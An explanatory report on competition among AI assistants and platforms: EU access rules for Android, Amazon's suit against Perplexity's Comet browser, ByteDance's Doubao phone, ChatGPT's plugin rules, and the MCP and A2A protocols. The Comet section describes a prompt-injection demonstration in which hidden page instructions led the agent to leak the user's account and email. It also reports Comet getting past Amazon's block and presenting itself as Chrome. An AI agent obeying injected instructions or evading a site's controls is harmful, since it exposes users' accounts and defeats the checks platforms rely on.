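Google will run the certification, which is a problem. Independent bodies will also certify assistants, but Google approves those bodies and appoints the one that hears appeals. One requirement is that an assistant be "adequately hardened against key agentic risks", which is much harder for a regulator to check than whether a connection works. Google can also temporarily suspend a rival if it has consistent evidence of practices that could seriously harm users. The April draft did not restrict the five functions that the final decision restricts. *Keeping the Gate* (2026), a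 Wolters Kluwer legal analysis that compares the two, points out that these are largely the functions that would make a rival most useful.

In its 2025 decision on the iPhone, the Commission said that a gatekeeper should have no discretion over which companies get access. *Keeping the Gate* suggests that the Commission may now see AI agents as riskier than headphones and watches, which seems a fair distinction. But the Commission could have let someone other than Google make the final decision. The list of restricted functions is also uneven, since Google may demand a certificate from an assistant that changes the phone's settings but not from one that listens through the microphone, although both need the user's consent.

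Wolters Kluwer also notes that Google will now have to publish fewer progress reports than the draft required, which will make it harder for competitors to spot delays. Several measures no longer require Google to provide a specific API and only describe what rivals must be able to do. Google can therefore choose a method that is better than that API or more awkward to use.

*Google is pushing back against opening up Android AI and Search* (Sood, 2026) reported on 29 September that Google had challenged both decisions in court. Google would find it harder than Apple to avoid the duty by withholding a product. Apple kept an unreleased version of Siri off European iPhones, while Google would have to remove functions that Gemini already has, though it could still hold back new ones.

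### Rival app stores and the British rules

Epic Games also sued Google, and did much better than it had against Apple. In December 2023 a jury found that Google had an illegal monopoly over Android app distribution. Judge James Donato ordered Google to carry rival app stores inside the Play Store and give them access to its catalogue of apps, and an appeals court upheld the order in July 2025. That November, Epic and Google proposed a settlement that would instead, until 2032, let people easily install approved rival stores from the web. They announced a revised worldwide settlement in March 2026, along with lower fees.

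Rival app stores matter less for AI assistants than the European decision does. ChatGPT and Claude are already in the Play Store, and Android has always let people install apps from elsewhere, though with warnings that deter many of them. A rival store would be useful if Google removed an assistant or delayed its updates. But it couldn't give the assistant a wake word, because the operating system controls that.

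Britain's competition regulator could also require Apple and Google to give rival assistants access to their phone software, but it has so far used its powers cautiously. In October 2025 the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) gave both companies "strategic market status" in mobile platforms, which covers their operating systems, app stores and browsers. The status imposes no duties by itself, but it lets the CMA set rules for how the companies treat others, including rules on assistants' access to the phone. In February 2026 the CMA instead proposed to accept commitments from both companies to review and rank apps fairly, and from Apple to consider requests for access to iPhone functions. None of these commitments would give a rival assistant the access to Android that the European Commission has ordered.

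The CMA also gave Google this status in search. It included AI Overviews (the AI summaries above Google's search results) and AI Mode, which lets people converse with the search engine. It left out the Gemini assistant for the time being, although AI Mode and Gemini can answer many of the same questions.

### ChatGPT's lead and Gemini's growth

ChatGPT is still the most popular assistant, but Gemini has gained on it. The table combines estimates from the American search case, the companies' own user counts and the June 2026 survey by Zou described earlier.

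| Measure | ChatGPT | Gemini |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the American market, December 2024 (OpenAI's estimate) | About 85% | 7% |
| Questions a day, March 2025 (Google's estimate) | 1.2 billion | 140 million |
| Users, around the start of 2026 (company figures) | 900 million a week | 750 million a month |
| Main assistant of American users, June 2026 (Zou's survey) | 58% | 25% |

These measures differ too much to give an exact trend. The user counts also make Gemini and ChatGPT look closer than they are, because Gemini's count includes people who use it only once a month, while ChatGPT's is weekly. AI Mode, which Google counts separately, had more than 75 million daily users in autumn 2025, and Google can offer it to everyone who uses its search engine.

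The best evidence against the capture argument is that ChatGPT succeeded without a platform of its own. Although Meta had placed Meta AI in apps with billions of users, Google estimated that it received about a sixth as many questions as ChatGPT in March 2025.

But ChatGPT had an unusual start. It launched in November 2022, more than a year before Google let Gemini replace its older assistant on Android phones in February 2024. Until then, ChatGPT competed with voice assistants that could set a timer but couldn't write a letter. A company launching an equally good assistant today would face a capable one already on the phone. OpenAI has also sought distribution through partnerships with Apple, Microsoft, T-Mobile and Yahoo, which suggests that it doesn't consider a website enough.

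Most ChatGPT users have used it for answers and writing, which require little access to the phone's functions. If people come to expect an assistant to act in their other apps, ChatGPT's early success will be a poor guide to how well it can compete without Google's permission to do so.

Gemini's growth fits the capture argument but doesn't prove it, because Google made the product much better at the same time as it put it in front of Android users. In September 2025 a popular image-editing tool took the Gemini app to the top of the free chart in Apple's American App Store. Those iPhone users chose to download the app, so some of Gemini's growth didn't come from Android.

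Researchers could help separate these causes by comparing Android users with iPhone users, adjusting for differences in income and age. If Gemini's share grew equally fast in both groups, its quality would be the more likely explanation. The European decision should allow a better test from 2027, when rival assistants are due to get Gemini's functions on Android phones in the EU but not in the United States. If rivals gain users faster in the EU, the functions probably mattered.

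## AI agents that use platforms without permission: Amazon and WeChat

The remedies described so far all depend on a platform's owner giving rivals access, willingly or under orders. An AI agent may not need that access, because it can read a web page or an app's screen and press buttons as a person would. Two companies tried this in 2025. Perplexity's browser shopped on Amazon for its users, and Amazon sued. ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, supplied a phone assistant that could operate WeChat, Taobao and other apps, and many of those apps blocked it within days.

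### Why agents might open walled gardens

*LLM Agents Are the Antidote to Walled Gardens* (Marro and Torr, 2026) argues that AI agents make connecting two services cheap and very hard to prevent. Marro and Torr, both at Oxford University, first circulated the paper in 2025.

Language models make it cheaper to connect services because they can translate between data formats. Two calendar services may store the same appointment differently, so a programmer who wants to connect them has to work out which fields match, write the code and fix it whenever either service changes. A language model can do most of this using the services' documentation. Once the model has written the code, a company can run it repeatedly without the model.

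A platform that offers no API will still find it hard to keep agents from connecting, because an agent can use the website made for people by reading the page, clicking the links and filling in the forms. Older programs that did this tended to fail when a site moved a button, but an agent can look for the button again. On WebArena, a test in which agents carry out tasks on realistic websites, the best score rose from about 9% in 2023 to 72% in January 2026, compared with 78% for people.

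Marro and Torr call the result "universal interoperability". They expect people to use several services at once, or move between them, without losing data or contacts. They think this could effectively end traditional network effects.

The evidence for cheaper connections is good, but the prediction about network effects is too strong. An agent that works through a website normally uses a person's account there. It could gather someone's WhatsApp and Signal messages in one place, much as Trillian did for AIM and MSN Messenger, but that person would still need a WhatsApp account to write to people on WhatsApp, and WhatsApp could close that account.

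### Risks and safeguards

Marro and Torr think agents are worth the risks, but they list many. Prompt injection can make an agent reveal passwords. An agent can also misread a data field and corrupt records without anyone noticing, and people who only supervise a system become worse at stepping in when it fails. Spammers benefit too. A program called Akirabot spammed more than 80,000 websites with messages written by an OpenAI model.

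Platforms may respond with measures that make the web worse for everyone, such as harder tests to prove that a visitor is human. Cloudflare, a company that protects websites, already sends suspected AI crawlers through decoy pages full of nonsense.

Users could also become locked in to agents instead of platforms. A company whose agent many people use could demand better terms from shops and favour those that pay. Ezrachi and Stucke had a similar fear about digital butlers in 2016.

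Under the safeguards that Marro and Torr want, websites could label their buttons and forms so that agents don't have to guess what each one does. Each agent would carry a signed document stating which parts of a service it may use, how often and on whose behalf. A separate program would check every action against that document before the agent took it, and another could stop the agent or undo what it had done. The checking program would have to be fast and seldom wrong, or users would spend their time approving harmless actions. Marro and Torr also want agents to record which services they considered and why they chose one, and they regard open-source agents as the best protection against hidden commercial deals.

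They accept that platforms have servers to pay for and may lose advertising income, so they think agents should respect the same fees, limits and contracts as human developers. This is reasonable, but it gives up much of the original argument, because an agent that respects contracts has to stay away from any platform whose contract bans agents.

### Masnick's case for building replacements

In *AI Might Be Our Best Shot At Taking Back The Open Web* (2026), published on Techdirt, the technology blog he runs, Mike Masnick suggests a way to avoid the platforms' terms altogether. He recalls learning to build websites in the 1990s by copying the code of pages he liked and changing it. Web design then became too complicated for most amateurs, and social networks removed the reason to try, since a post on Facebook took no skill and reached more people.

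Masnick thinks coding agents can reverse both changes, because people only have to describe what they want. On a Saturday he mostly spent putting up a fence, he had one build a video conferencing system with features he couldn't find elsewhere. His staff have used it for meetings.

Nobody can block or sue Masnick for using his own software, but it works because his colleagues will open whatever link he sends them. A homemade replacement for WeChat would have no other users, just as a homemade shop would have nothing to sell. Coding agents remove the technical barrier Masnick describes but do much less to overcome network effects.

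### How Perplexity's browser shopped on Amazon

Comet is a web browser with an AI assistant built into it. A user who is logged in to Amazon can ask the assistant to find some batteries and buy them. According to Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026), a law firm's commentary, it works in four steps:

1. Comet loads Amazon's page on the user's computer, as any browser would.
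2. The assistant takes a picture of the page and sends it to Perplexity's servers.
3. The servers send back an instruction, such as which product to open.
4. The assistant carries it out in the browser, and the process starts again.

Perplexity had previously used a different method. According to a letter from Amazon's lawyer, *Demand to Cease and Desist* (Kaba, 2025), in November 2024 Perplexity placed customers' orders through a few of its own Amazon accounts, which could make returns difficult for customers. Perplexity agreed to stop, and to keep its agents off Amazon until the companies had agreed on terms.

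Amazon discovered in August 2025 that Comet was shopping in its customers' accounts. PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace* reports, citing Amazon's court complaint, that Amazon added a technical barrier on 19 August and that Perplexity released within 24 hours a version of Comet that got past it. Amazon complained to Perplexity's chief executive twice in September, sent the lawyer's letter on 31 October and sued within days.

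Amazon added wording to its website's code in 2025 to turn away agents from Google, after similar restrictions on Perplexity, Anthropic and OpenAI, according to Battelle Media's *The Tech Industry Is Locking AI Into Old Models*, which cites The Information.

### Amazon's complaints and Perplexity's reply

Amazon's main complaint was that Comet concealed its identity. The browser presented itself to Amazon's site as Google Chrome, although Amazon's conditions require agents to identify themselves. Amazon says it can't monitor agents or stop harmful ones if they look like ordinary customers.

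Educated Guesswork's *Notes on Amazon v. Perplexity*, a blog post by a former Mozilla employee, points out that other browsers, including Vivaldi and Brave, also often identify themselves as Chrome, because many sites work badly with browsers they don't recognise. This is a fair explanation for a new browser, but a weaker one after Amazon had repeatedly asked Perplexity to identify its agent. However, Amazon wanted to identify agents partly so that it could block them, so by complying Perplexity would have helped Amazon block its own product. A duty to identify agents would be easier to defend if sites were allowed to block only the dangerous ones.

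The security complaint has more substance. Educated Guesswork describes a demonstration by Brave in which a user asked Comet to summarise a Reddit page. Hidden instructions on the page (a prompt injection) led the assistant to hand over the user's Perplexity account and take email from Gmail. A dishonest seller could hide similar instructions in a product photo on Amazon. The post argues that ordinary browser flaws can do as much damage, and that this risk alone probably doesn't explain why Amazon sued. However, browser makers can usually fix an ordinary flaw once they know about it, whereas they can't yet reliably fix prompt injection. Amazon faces the same problem with Nova Act, its own web agent.

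Amazon also said that Comet made shopping worse. For example, it might miss the best price or delivery option, and it didn't offer to add a product to a delivery already on its way. This is Amazon's weakest complaint, since customers who dislike the results can stop using Comet.

Perplexity replied that an agent works for its user and should have the user's rights, so companies have no right to discriminate against people because of the AI they have chosen to represent them (Digital Commerce 360, 2025). It added that Comet keeps passwords on the user's device and that easier shopping would bring Amazon more sales.

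Amazon compared Comet with online travel agencies that sell airline tickets and with food delivery apps, which it said should respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. But a delivery company is an intermediary between the restaurant and the diner, while someone using Comet has an Amazon account and pays Amazon directly. Comet is more like a secretary who logs in and orders for an employer. Unlike a secretary, though, it sends pictures of the account to a company that serves many other people, and it can repeat the same mistake in thousands of accounts at once.

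### What Amazon could lose in advertising

Amazon earned about $68.6 billion from advertising in 2025, according to PYMNTS's *Perplexity Asks Federal Court to Lift Amazon Shopping Agent Ban*. Sellers pay Amazon to show their products near the top of search results. An agent told to find the cheapest suitable batteries can ignore those products. Perplexity told the court that AI agents "don't have eyeballs" for Amazon's advertisements.

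If AI agents did a tenth of the shopping on Amazon and ignored every advertisement, and advertisers cut their spending in proportion, Amazon would lose about $6.9 billion a year in advertising revenue. The real loss could be smaller, because Amazon also sells advertisements outside its shop and sellers might pay for new ways to influence agents.

Amazon would still earn money when an agent bought something from it, but the agent might buy elsewhere. Battelle Media argues that a personal agent could easily compare Amazon's prices and delivery with those of Walmart or a small shop, and that Amazon is "refusing to compete". People can already make these comparisons, but doing so takes time, and an agent could do it for every purchase.

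Amazon doesn't intend to keep all agents out forever. Storyboard18 reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, has spoken of plans to work with other companies' agents. Amazon would choose which agents to admit and could negotiate over whether they showed its advertisements. Apple is in a similar position when it chooses which assistants to admit to Siri.

### The rulings so far

Amazon sued under the federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which forbids intentionally accessing a computer without authorisation, and a similar Californian law. It relied on a 2016 case in which Facebook had sued a company called Power Ventures. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) explains that the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, let Facebook withdraw Power Ventures' access even though users had willingly shared their passwords. Power Ventures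 broke the law by continuing after Facebook told it to stop.

On 9 March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney called the Amazon case a close question but temporarily banned Comet's assistant from Amazon. She thought Perplexity needed Amazon's permission as well as the user's, according to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026). The Ninth Circuit paused the ban before it took effect, so the assistant could stay on Amazon, as Bloomberg Law reported in *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026).

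On 4 August three appeals judges lifted the ban. They reasoned that the user accesses Amazon's servers with the assistant's help, and that Perplexity doesn't, because its own servers don't communicate with Amazon's. They also ruled out the assistant as the one accessing Amazon because it is "a tool, not a person", as quoted in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026). The judges noted that people can go to prison for breaking this law. If they accepted Amazon's interpretation, prosecutors might be able to charge ordinary customers with helping Perplexity.

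Amazon asked the court to reconsider. MLex's *Software group backs rehearing in Amazon case against Perplexity AI* (2026) reports that a software industry association supported Amazon, because the decision left companies unsure when an agent's operator is responsible for what the agent does. The court refused on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). The case goes back to the trial court without a temporary ban.

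The association has a point, because the location of a company's servers doesn't reliably show who controls an agent. Amazon's lawyer told the judges that the shopping would stop if someone cut Comet's connection to Perplexity. Educated Guesswork replies that Perplexity could put a smaller model on the user's computer so the agent would work without the connection, and that Amazon would probably be no happier. But the post also warns that Perplexity could send the browser instructions the user never asked for. Amazon would see the same kind of traffic whether or not the user had asked for them.

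### What Amazon can still do

The judges ruled only on whether Perplexity had accessed Amazon's computers under the two laws. Wilson Sonsini lists other claims that companies could bring against agent makers, including breach of contract, interference with their property or business, and breach of the law that protects technical locks on copyrighted works. It advises agent makers not to connect their own servers directly to other companies' sites. An agent that browses from its maker's data centre may therefore have less legal protection than Comet.

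Perplexity's win in court also didn't give it a right to use Amazon's service. Amazon can keep trying to detect and block Comet, and the court said in a footnote that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms for users. Amazon might therefore be able to close the accounts of customers who shop with an agent.

Eric Goldman, the law professor whose blog McCarthy was writing on, sees problems both with letting sites enforce such terms and with preventing them from doing so. If any site could make its terms legally binding on visitors, people might get into serious trouble for using the wrong software. But a site needs some power to keep attackers out, and Amazon had clearly said it didn't want these agents. Educated Guesswork adds that a site could use the same reasoning against browsers that block advertisements.

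### The Doubao phone

ByteDance had a more powerful way to operate other companies' services. Its Doubao assistant came with the Nubia M153, a phone that the Chinese manufacturer ZTE launched on 1 December 2025 for 3,499 yuan, about $495. Yicai Global's *WeChat, Some Chinese Banking Apps Block Access to ByteDance's New AI Agent* says the phone was only for developers and people in the industry, but all 30,000 sold on the first day, according to Huxiu's *豆包手机二代开售* (2026).

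A user could ask Doubao for the cheapest pair of a particular shoe. The assistant would open the shopping apps Taobao, JD and Pinduoduo in turn, compare prices, collect coupons and put the cheapest pair in the basket, leaving the user to pay. It worked by looking at the screen and tapping it. ZTE had given it a system permission that ordinary apps can't normally get.

ByteDance thus had the kind of access to the phone that Apple and Google have mostly kept for their own assistants. Huxiu's *豆包二代手机幕后* (2026) reports that ByteDance had approached Honor, Samsung and OPPO about a partnership without success, and that leading phone makers mostly preferred to develop their own AI. ByteDance did not have permission from the companies whose apps Doubao was using, and they reacted within days.

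| App | Response in December 2025 |
|---|---|
| WeChat | Logged users out because of an "abnormality in the login environment"; denied taking any specific action |
| Taobao and other Alibaba shopping and ticketing apps | Reportedly blocked logins from the phone |
| Alipay | Blocked the phone |
| Agricultural Bank of China and China Construction Bank | Told users to switch the assistant off before continuing |

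ByteDance quickly gave way and withdrew Doubao's ability to operate WeChat. Tech Edition (2025) reported that the company also stopped the assistant from collecting the rewards that apps offer to regular users. Caixin Global's *ByteDance Riles Smartphone Ecosystem With AI Pitch* (2025) describes further limits on the assistant's use of financial apps and games.

WeChat risked little in a confrontation because daily life in China depends on it. In *China's Agentic AI Controversy*, Sacks (2026) asked whether anyone would buy a phone that couldn't use services like WeChat. Resale prices suggest that many people wouldn't. A second-hand M153 sold for over 10,000 yuan at first, but after the blocks the price fell to 2,000 to 3,000 yuan, less than the phone had cost new.

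### Security or competition in China

The apps had real security concerns. Banks couldn't distinguish Doubao's taps from a customer's, according to Sacks, which made fraud harder to detect. In a widely shared video, a user found their bank balance in Doubao on other devices where they had logged in. Pony Ma, who runs WeChat's owner Tencent, told employees it was extremely unsafe and irresponsible to record people's screens and send the recordings to the cloud.

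Doubao's defenders thought the app companies were protecting their business. If people ask an assistant for shoes, the assistant determines which shop they see first, and Taobao becomes a supplier that competes on price.

WeChat's later conduct supports the commercial explanation. Huxiu's September article reports that WeChat has agreed to work with assistants from phone makers including Huawei and Xiaomi, but not with ByteDance's. WeChat still excludes ByteDance's second phone, even though it mostly asks for permission. The exclusion might at first have been because Doubao took over the screen without asking. ByteDance also competes with Tencent more directly than phone makers do, since it owns Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok.

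### The second phone and Chinese rules

ByteDance started negotiating with app makers, and by January 2026 it had partial permission from some ride-hailing, food delivery and ticketing companies, according to TechNode's *ByteDance to launch second-generation Doubao phone in Q2, sources say* (2026). In April, TechNode's *Doubao 2 AI smartphone tipped for Q2 debut* (2026) also reported limited agreements with Alibaba's platforms.

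The Chinese government did not publicly take sides. According to TechNode's *ByteDance denies reports of regulatory meeting over Doubao AI phone* (2025), a source denied reports that regulators had summoned ByteDance's executives in December. People in the industry told Sacks that regulators wanted to see how people used the phone before deciding what to do. On 15 July 2026 the internet regulator published a list of seven registered AI services that run on phones, including those of Apple, Huawei, Xiaomi and the new Doubao phone. Its Beijing office also registered the Doubao assistant under China's rules for generative AI. This allowed ByteDance and ZTE to sell the phone to the public, but it did not require WeChat or Taobao to give the assistant access.

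The second phone, the Nubia NaviX Ultra, went on sale in September 2026 from 5,999 yuan. Doubao now mainly uses connections that app makers have chosen to open. It can still tap through apps on the screen, but *Doubao consumer launch puts system-level AI agents in focus* (Ma, 2026) reports that ByteDance offers this only as a test feature. ByteDance has also published a proposed standard for app makers to declare what an assistant may do on their screens, with a 30-day notice period. Huxiu suspects that ByteDance wants to write the rules for the whole industry.

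Huxiu reported that in tests at the launch, Doubao could not operate WeChat, Taobao or the food delivery app Meituan, and only ByteDance's own apps worked smoothly. The agreements with Alibaba evidently did not yet cover ordinary shopping on Taobao.

### Whether the ability to connect is enough

As Marro and Torr say, agents can now use services that were never designed for them. But a platform can stop an agent without making its screens unreadable, by acting against the user's account, which hurts the user more than the maker of the agent. That threat is strongest where people have the most to lose. Someone whom Amazon bans can shop elsewhere, and Amazon loses the sales, whereas a WeChat ban takes away a user's contacts and a way to pay, with little effect on WeChat. Agents are therefore least able to force their way into services with strong network effects, although those are the walled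 gardens that Marro and Torr most want to open.

Lawsuits are another obstacle, even when the platform loses. Perplexity could afford to fight Amazon through a ban and an appeal, but a start-up with a similar product might have given up when it received the lawyer's letter. The Ninth Circuit's ruling removed one legal threat, but only in the western United States and only for agents that work much like Comet.

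The Doubao phone's problems could recur under the European decision on Android. From 2027 Google will have to let approved rival assistants operate apps through the screen, which is roughly what ZTE let Doubao do. But the decision doesn't bind the companies that make the apps. A bank or a shop could still refuse to work with an assistant, and users would have little recourse unless another law prohibited the refusal.

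Still, using services without permission gave both companies some bargaining power. ByteDance obtained its first partial permissions within two months of launching a phone that showed what its assistant could do. Ride-hailing and delivery companies want orders and may not mind where they come from. Platforms that earn money from people's attention have more reason to refuse, so agent makers will probably have to negotiate with them, perhaps through shared protocols that let each side set its terms.

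## ChatGPT's app directory and open protocols for agents

Other companies need OpenAI's permission to appear in ChatGPT's app directory, just as OpenAI needed Meta's to offer ChatGPT on WhatsApp and needs Apple's to do more on the iPhone. ChatGPT has 1.2 billion weekly users, and OpenAI decides which outside apps ChatGPT recommends to them, what those apps may sell and how much they learn about users. The apps connect through an open protocol that rival assistants also use. This makes it easier for developers to take their work elsewhere, but it doesn't require OpenAI to accept their apps.

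### How apps run inside ChatGPT

OpenAI first let outside companies add functions to ChatGPT in March 2023 and dropped that system about a year later. The current system began in October 2025 with a few partners, including Booking.com, Spotify and the property site Zillow. That December, OpenAI began accepting submissions from all developers and added a directory of approved apps, as it announced in *Developers can now submit apps to ChatGPT* (2025).

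OpenAI now calls these apps plugins. Someone looking for a flat can connect a property company's plugin, then name it in a message or choose it from a menu. ChatGPT then fetches listings from the company and can show them on a map in the conversation. It can also suggest a plugin that the user didn't ask for, based on the conversation, the user's preferences and how people use each plugin.

In September 2026, OpenAI let developers build full apps inside ChatGPT, with their own panels and menus, according to Shipper (2026) in *Vibe Check*. CNA's *ChatGPT maker wants to be the App Store for AI* (2026) names Adobe among the companies that can offer software there.

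OpenAI tells users what kinds of data a plugin may receive before they connect it, and they can disconnect it at any time. OpenAI's *Plugin guidelines* allow developers to ask only for the information they need for the task. A property plugin may ask for a maximum rent, but not for the whole conversation or the user's exact address. Plugins may not collect passwords, card details or protected health information.

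These are good privacy rules, but they leave developers knowing much less than OpenAI. The property company receives one search, while OpenAI has the rest of the conversation, which may include why the person is moving, what they earn and which other plugins they tried.

### Approval and recommendations

To get a plugin into the directory, a developer verifies its identity and gives OpenAI the address of the server that runs the plugin. OpenAI scans the server to find out what the plugin can do, then reviews the application. OpenAI's *Submit plugins* asks for at least five test requests that the plugin should handle and three that it should not. If the developer later changes the description of the plugin's functions, OpenAI has to approve the new version too.

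OpenAI's app review is much like Apple's review of iPhone apps, and developers have similar complaints. In *ChatGPT App Store is open for submissions*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, one developer wrote that an app had been under review for 25 days and that the directory seemed to list mostly products from large software companies. A single complaint doesn't show how long most developers wait.

OpenAI may promote plugins that are useful and popular, either in the directory or through ChatGPT's suggestions, but it hasn't published a formula for choosing them. A suggestion during a conversation probably matters more than a place in the directory, because someone who asks for a hotel may see only one plugin. OpenAI bans descriptions that steer ChatGPT towards a developer's own plugin or away from a competitor's. The ban protects developers from each other but doesn't stop OpenAI from favouring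 its own products or a partner's. There appears to be no public evidence that it has done so with plugins.

OpenAI also expects a plugin to do something that ChatGPT can't already do, which gets harder as OpenAI adds functions. In September 2026 OpenAI introduced its own programs for documents, spreadsheets and slides. Shipper says it wants them to replace tools such as Google Docs, Microsoft Word and Notion. OpenAI could use the rule to reject a rival document editor. Shipper also found that OpenAI's agent works much faster in OpenAI's own documents than in Google Docs, which it has to operate through a browser.

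### Sales and fees

Plugins can sell only physical goods and must send buyers to the seller's own website to pay. OpenAI has not announced a commission on these sales.

The rules for digital products are stricter. A music service can let existing subscribers use their accounts through ChatGPT, but it can't sell a subscription there. It may explain that a feature needs a better plan and link to a page describing the plans, but it can't link to a page where the user can pay. Apple restricted payment links similarly until courts and regulators intervened, though Apple did so to protect its commission and OpenAI has none. OpenAI has said it is exploring ways for developers to sell digital goods.

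OpenAI also forbids developers from charging higher prices in their plugins than they do elsewhere, or offering worse versions of the same features. It allows temporary discounts on other platforms. The rule protects ChatGPT's users, but if OpenAI introduced a commission, developers would have to absorb it or raise their prices everywhere, not just in ChatGPT.

OpenAI has already tried to handle payments itself. In September 2025 it launched Instant Checkout, which let people buy products without leaving ChatGPT. *Walmart drops OpenAI checkout and deploys Sparky on AI platforms* (Albu, 2026) reports that Walmart offered about 200,000 products this way from November, but that customers were only about a third as likely to complete a purchase as those who clicked through to its website. Walmart dropped Instant Checkout in March 2026 and put its own shopping assistant, Sparky, into ChatGPT,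 so that customers paid through Walmart's system.

EconoTimes' *OpenAI Shifts ChatGPT Business Push to Discovery After Discontinuing Checkout Initiative* (2026) reports that OpenAI has ended Instant Checkout, although its guidelines still listed the feature in October as a test for selected partners. Walmart's experience suggests that a large seller can refuse an assistant's terms, but a small shop with few customers of its own would find that harder.

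### Dots and Muse

In autumn 2026 OpenAI and Meta launched personal agents that keep working after the user puts the phone away. OpenAI's agents, called Dots, each have a computer in the cloud and can read email, use other apps and start tasks without being asked. When Shipper was rescheduling a flight, a Dot warned that the new time clashed with a meeting request Shipper hadn't read yet. The Dot also dropped messages and had trouble with permissions.

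Meta launched its agent, Muse, on 8 September. Ten days later, Muse overtook ChatGPT at the top of Apple's App Store ranking, according to PYMNTS's *Meta’s Muse Tops ChatGPT as AI Agents Head for Checkout* (2026). Mark Zuckerberg said on 21 October that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up accounts, or roughly one person in 40.

OpenAI announced Dots on 29 September, at first mainly for subscribers to its more expensive plans. On 2 December it extended Dots to subscribers on the $20-a-month Plus plan and to users in Europe (OpenAI, *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*). *OpenAI Takes Dots to ChatGPT Plus Users Worldwide* (Faisal, 2026) reports that European consumers still couldn't use Muse or Anthropic's competing agent, Claude Duet.

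OpenAI doesn't appear to have published how many people use Dots. ChatGPT has more than 100 million paid users, including employees of businesses, according to *챗GPT 유료 구독자 1억 명 넘었지만…Dots 문자 대화는 프로 요금제 전용* (송, 2026). Many of them may never have tried a Dot.

Muse's quick start fits the capture argument better than Meta AI's record does, since Meta can promote Muse to billions of people. But a high App Store ranking and new accounts don't show that people rely on an agent.

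These agents could also make leaving harder. A person can switch chatbots by opening another website and asking the same question, but switching agents means reconnecting email, calendar and shopping accounts, granting permissions again and explaining which tasks need approval. Three weeks after Muse's launch, Shipper was already telling committed users of Muse and similar agents that switching to a Dot probably wasn't worth it unless they also used ChatGPT or OpenAI's coding agent heavily.

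The agents also depend on other companies' platforms. In November 2026 OpenAI launched ChatGPT Wallet, which lets Dots pay with a user's card without seeing the card details. The user has to authorise every purchase. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) tells businesses to check that they aren't blocking agents by accident, but a shop such as Amazon can still block them on purpose. OpenAI takes no share of these purchases for now, according to *What ChatGPT Wallet means for OpenAI's revenue* (Owen, 2026).

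### Balfour's cycle of opening and closing

Brian Balfour, who founded the business training company Reforge, argues that OpenAI's generosity to developers won't last. He describes a three-step cycle in *The Next Great Distribution Shift*. A platform's owner first works out what will keep competitors away, such as Facebook's data on who knows whom. The owner then opens the platform so that outside developers help build that advantage. When users have little choice but to stay, the owner closes the platform to make money.

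Facebook is the clearest case of a platform that attracted developers with generous terms and later tightened them. In 2007 it had 25 million users, against MySpace's 107 million. It invited developers to build apps, let them advertise freely through users' friends and took none of their revenue. Two years later it had 250 million users, and it then limited that advertising, took 30% of payments inside apps and built its own versions of popular apps. BandPage, which made pages for musicians, lost about 90% of its traffic when Facebook removed the feature it relied on.

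Balfour expected ChatGPT to be the next platform to go through this cycle. By Balfour's account, owners close a platform in three ways, and OpenAI had made little use of any of them by December 2026.

| Way of closing a platform | What OpenAI has done |
|---|---|
| Build its own versions of popular apps | Introduced document, spreadsheet and slide programs in September 2026 |
| Take a share of developers' revenue | Announced no commission on plugin sales |
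| Reduce free visibility and sell advertising | Began testing advertisements in February 2026, with no sign that plugins must pay for placement |

Since 20 November 2026, companies that resell direct access to OpenAI's models have needed its approval, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Adds Review and Approval Before Direct Model Access* (2026). Ordinary apps that use a model for their own features don't need it. But OpenAI has also let subscribers use their paid allowance outside ChatGPT, in about 15 partners' apps.

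OpenAI is therefore still mostly in Balfour's second step. But ChatGPT was never as open to developers as Facebook was in 2007, because OpenAI reviewed apps and banned digital sales from the start. Apple also took a 30% commission from the App Store's first day, a time Balfour counts as part of the generous period.

The cycle is useful as a warning but unreliable as a forecast. Balfour chose platforms that became dominant and then tightened their rules, and left out those that stayed open or never became popular. The platforms took anywhere from about two years (Facebook) to two decades (Google) to close, so almost no platform's history could prove the theory wrong. Some writers compare OpenAI to AOL, which moved in the opposite direction, from closed to open. The cycle's last step works only if developers and users can't easily leave, which depends partly on the protocols they use.

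### How a request travels between an assistant and a service

Without a common protocol, ten assistants and a hundred services would need a thousand separate connections. With one, each assistant and each service needs to support it once, which makes 110. Anthropic released the Model Context Protocol (MCP) for this purpose in November 2024. Its engineers David Soria Parra and Justin Spahr-Summers wrote it, and ChatGPT's plugins use it. A search for a flat would work like this:

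1. The property company runs an MCP server, a program that lists the tools it offers. Each entry gives a tool's name, what it does and what information it needs.
2. When the user connects the plugin, ChatGPT downloads the list. If the service needs an account, the user logs in with the property company, which gives ChatGPT a limited key instead of the password.
3. The user asks for a flat in Leeds for up to £1,200 a month. The language model compares this request with the list and chooses the search tool.
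4. ChatGPT sends the server a short message containing the tool's name, the city and the maximum rent.
5. The server searches the company's database and returns the matching flats.
6. The model uses the results to write an answer, or ChatGPT displays them on a map.

Google announced the Agent2Agent protocol, or A2A, in April 2025. It lets one AI agent give work to another. Suppose the user has found a flat and asks for a quote from a removal company that has its own agent:

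1. The user's assistant reads the removal agent's "agent card", a file that gives its abilities, its address and how to log in.
2. The assistant sends the moving date and both addresses, and the removal agent opens a task.
3. The removal agent works out a price using its own model and data, which the assistant can't see. If it needs to know how many rooms there are, it marks the task as waiting for information, and the assistant asks the user.
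4. The removal agent returns the quote and marks the task as finished, and the assistant shows the quote to the user.

The two protocols can work together. The removal agent might use MCP to check the company's booking calendar before it answers through A2A.

### Who governs the protocols

Both protocols now belong to the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts shared software projects. Google transferred A2A in June 2025, with support from Amazon Web Services, Cisco, Microsoft, Salesforce, SAP and ServiceNow. By then, more than 100 companies backed A2A, many of them business software makers. IBM merged a competing protocol into A2A that August.

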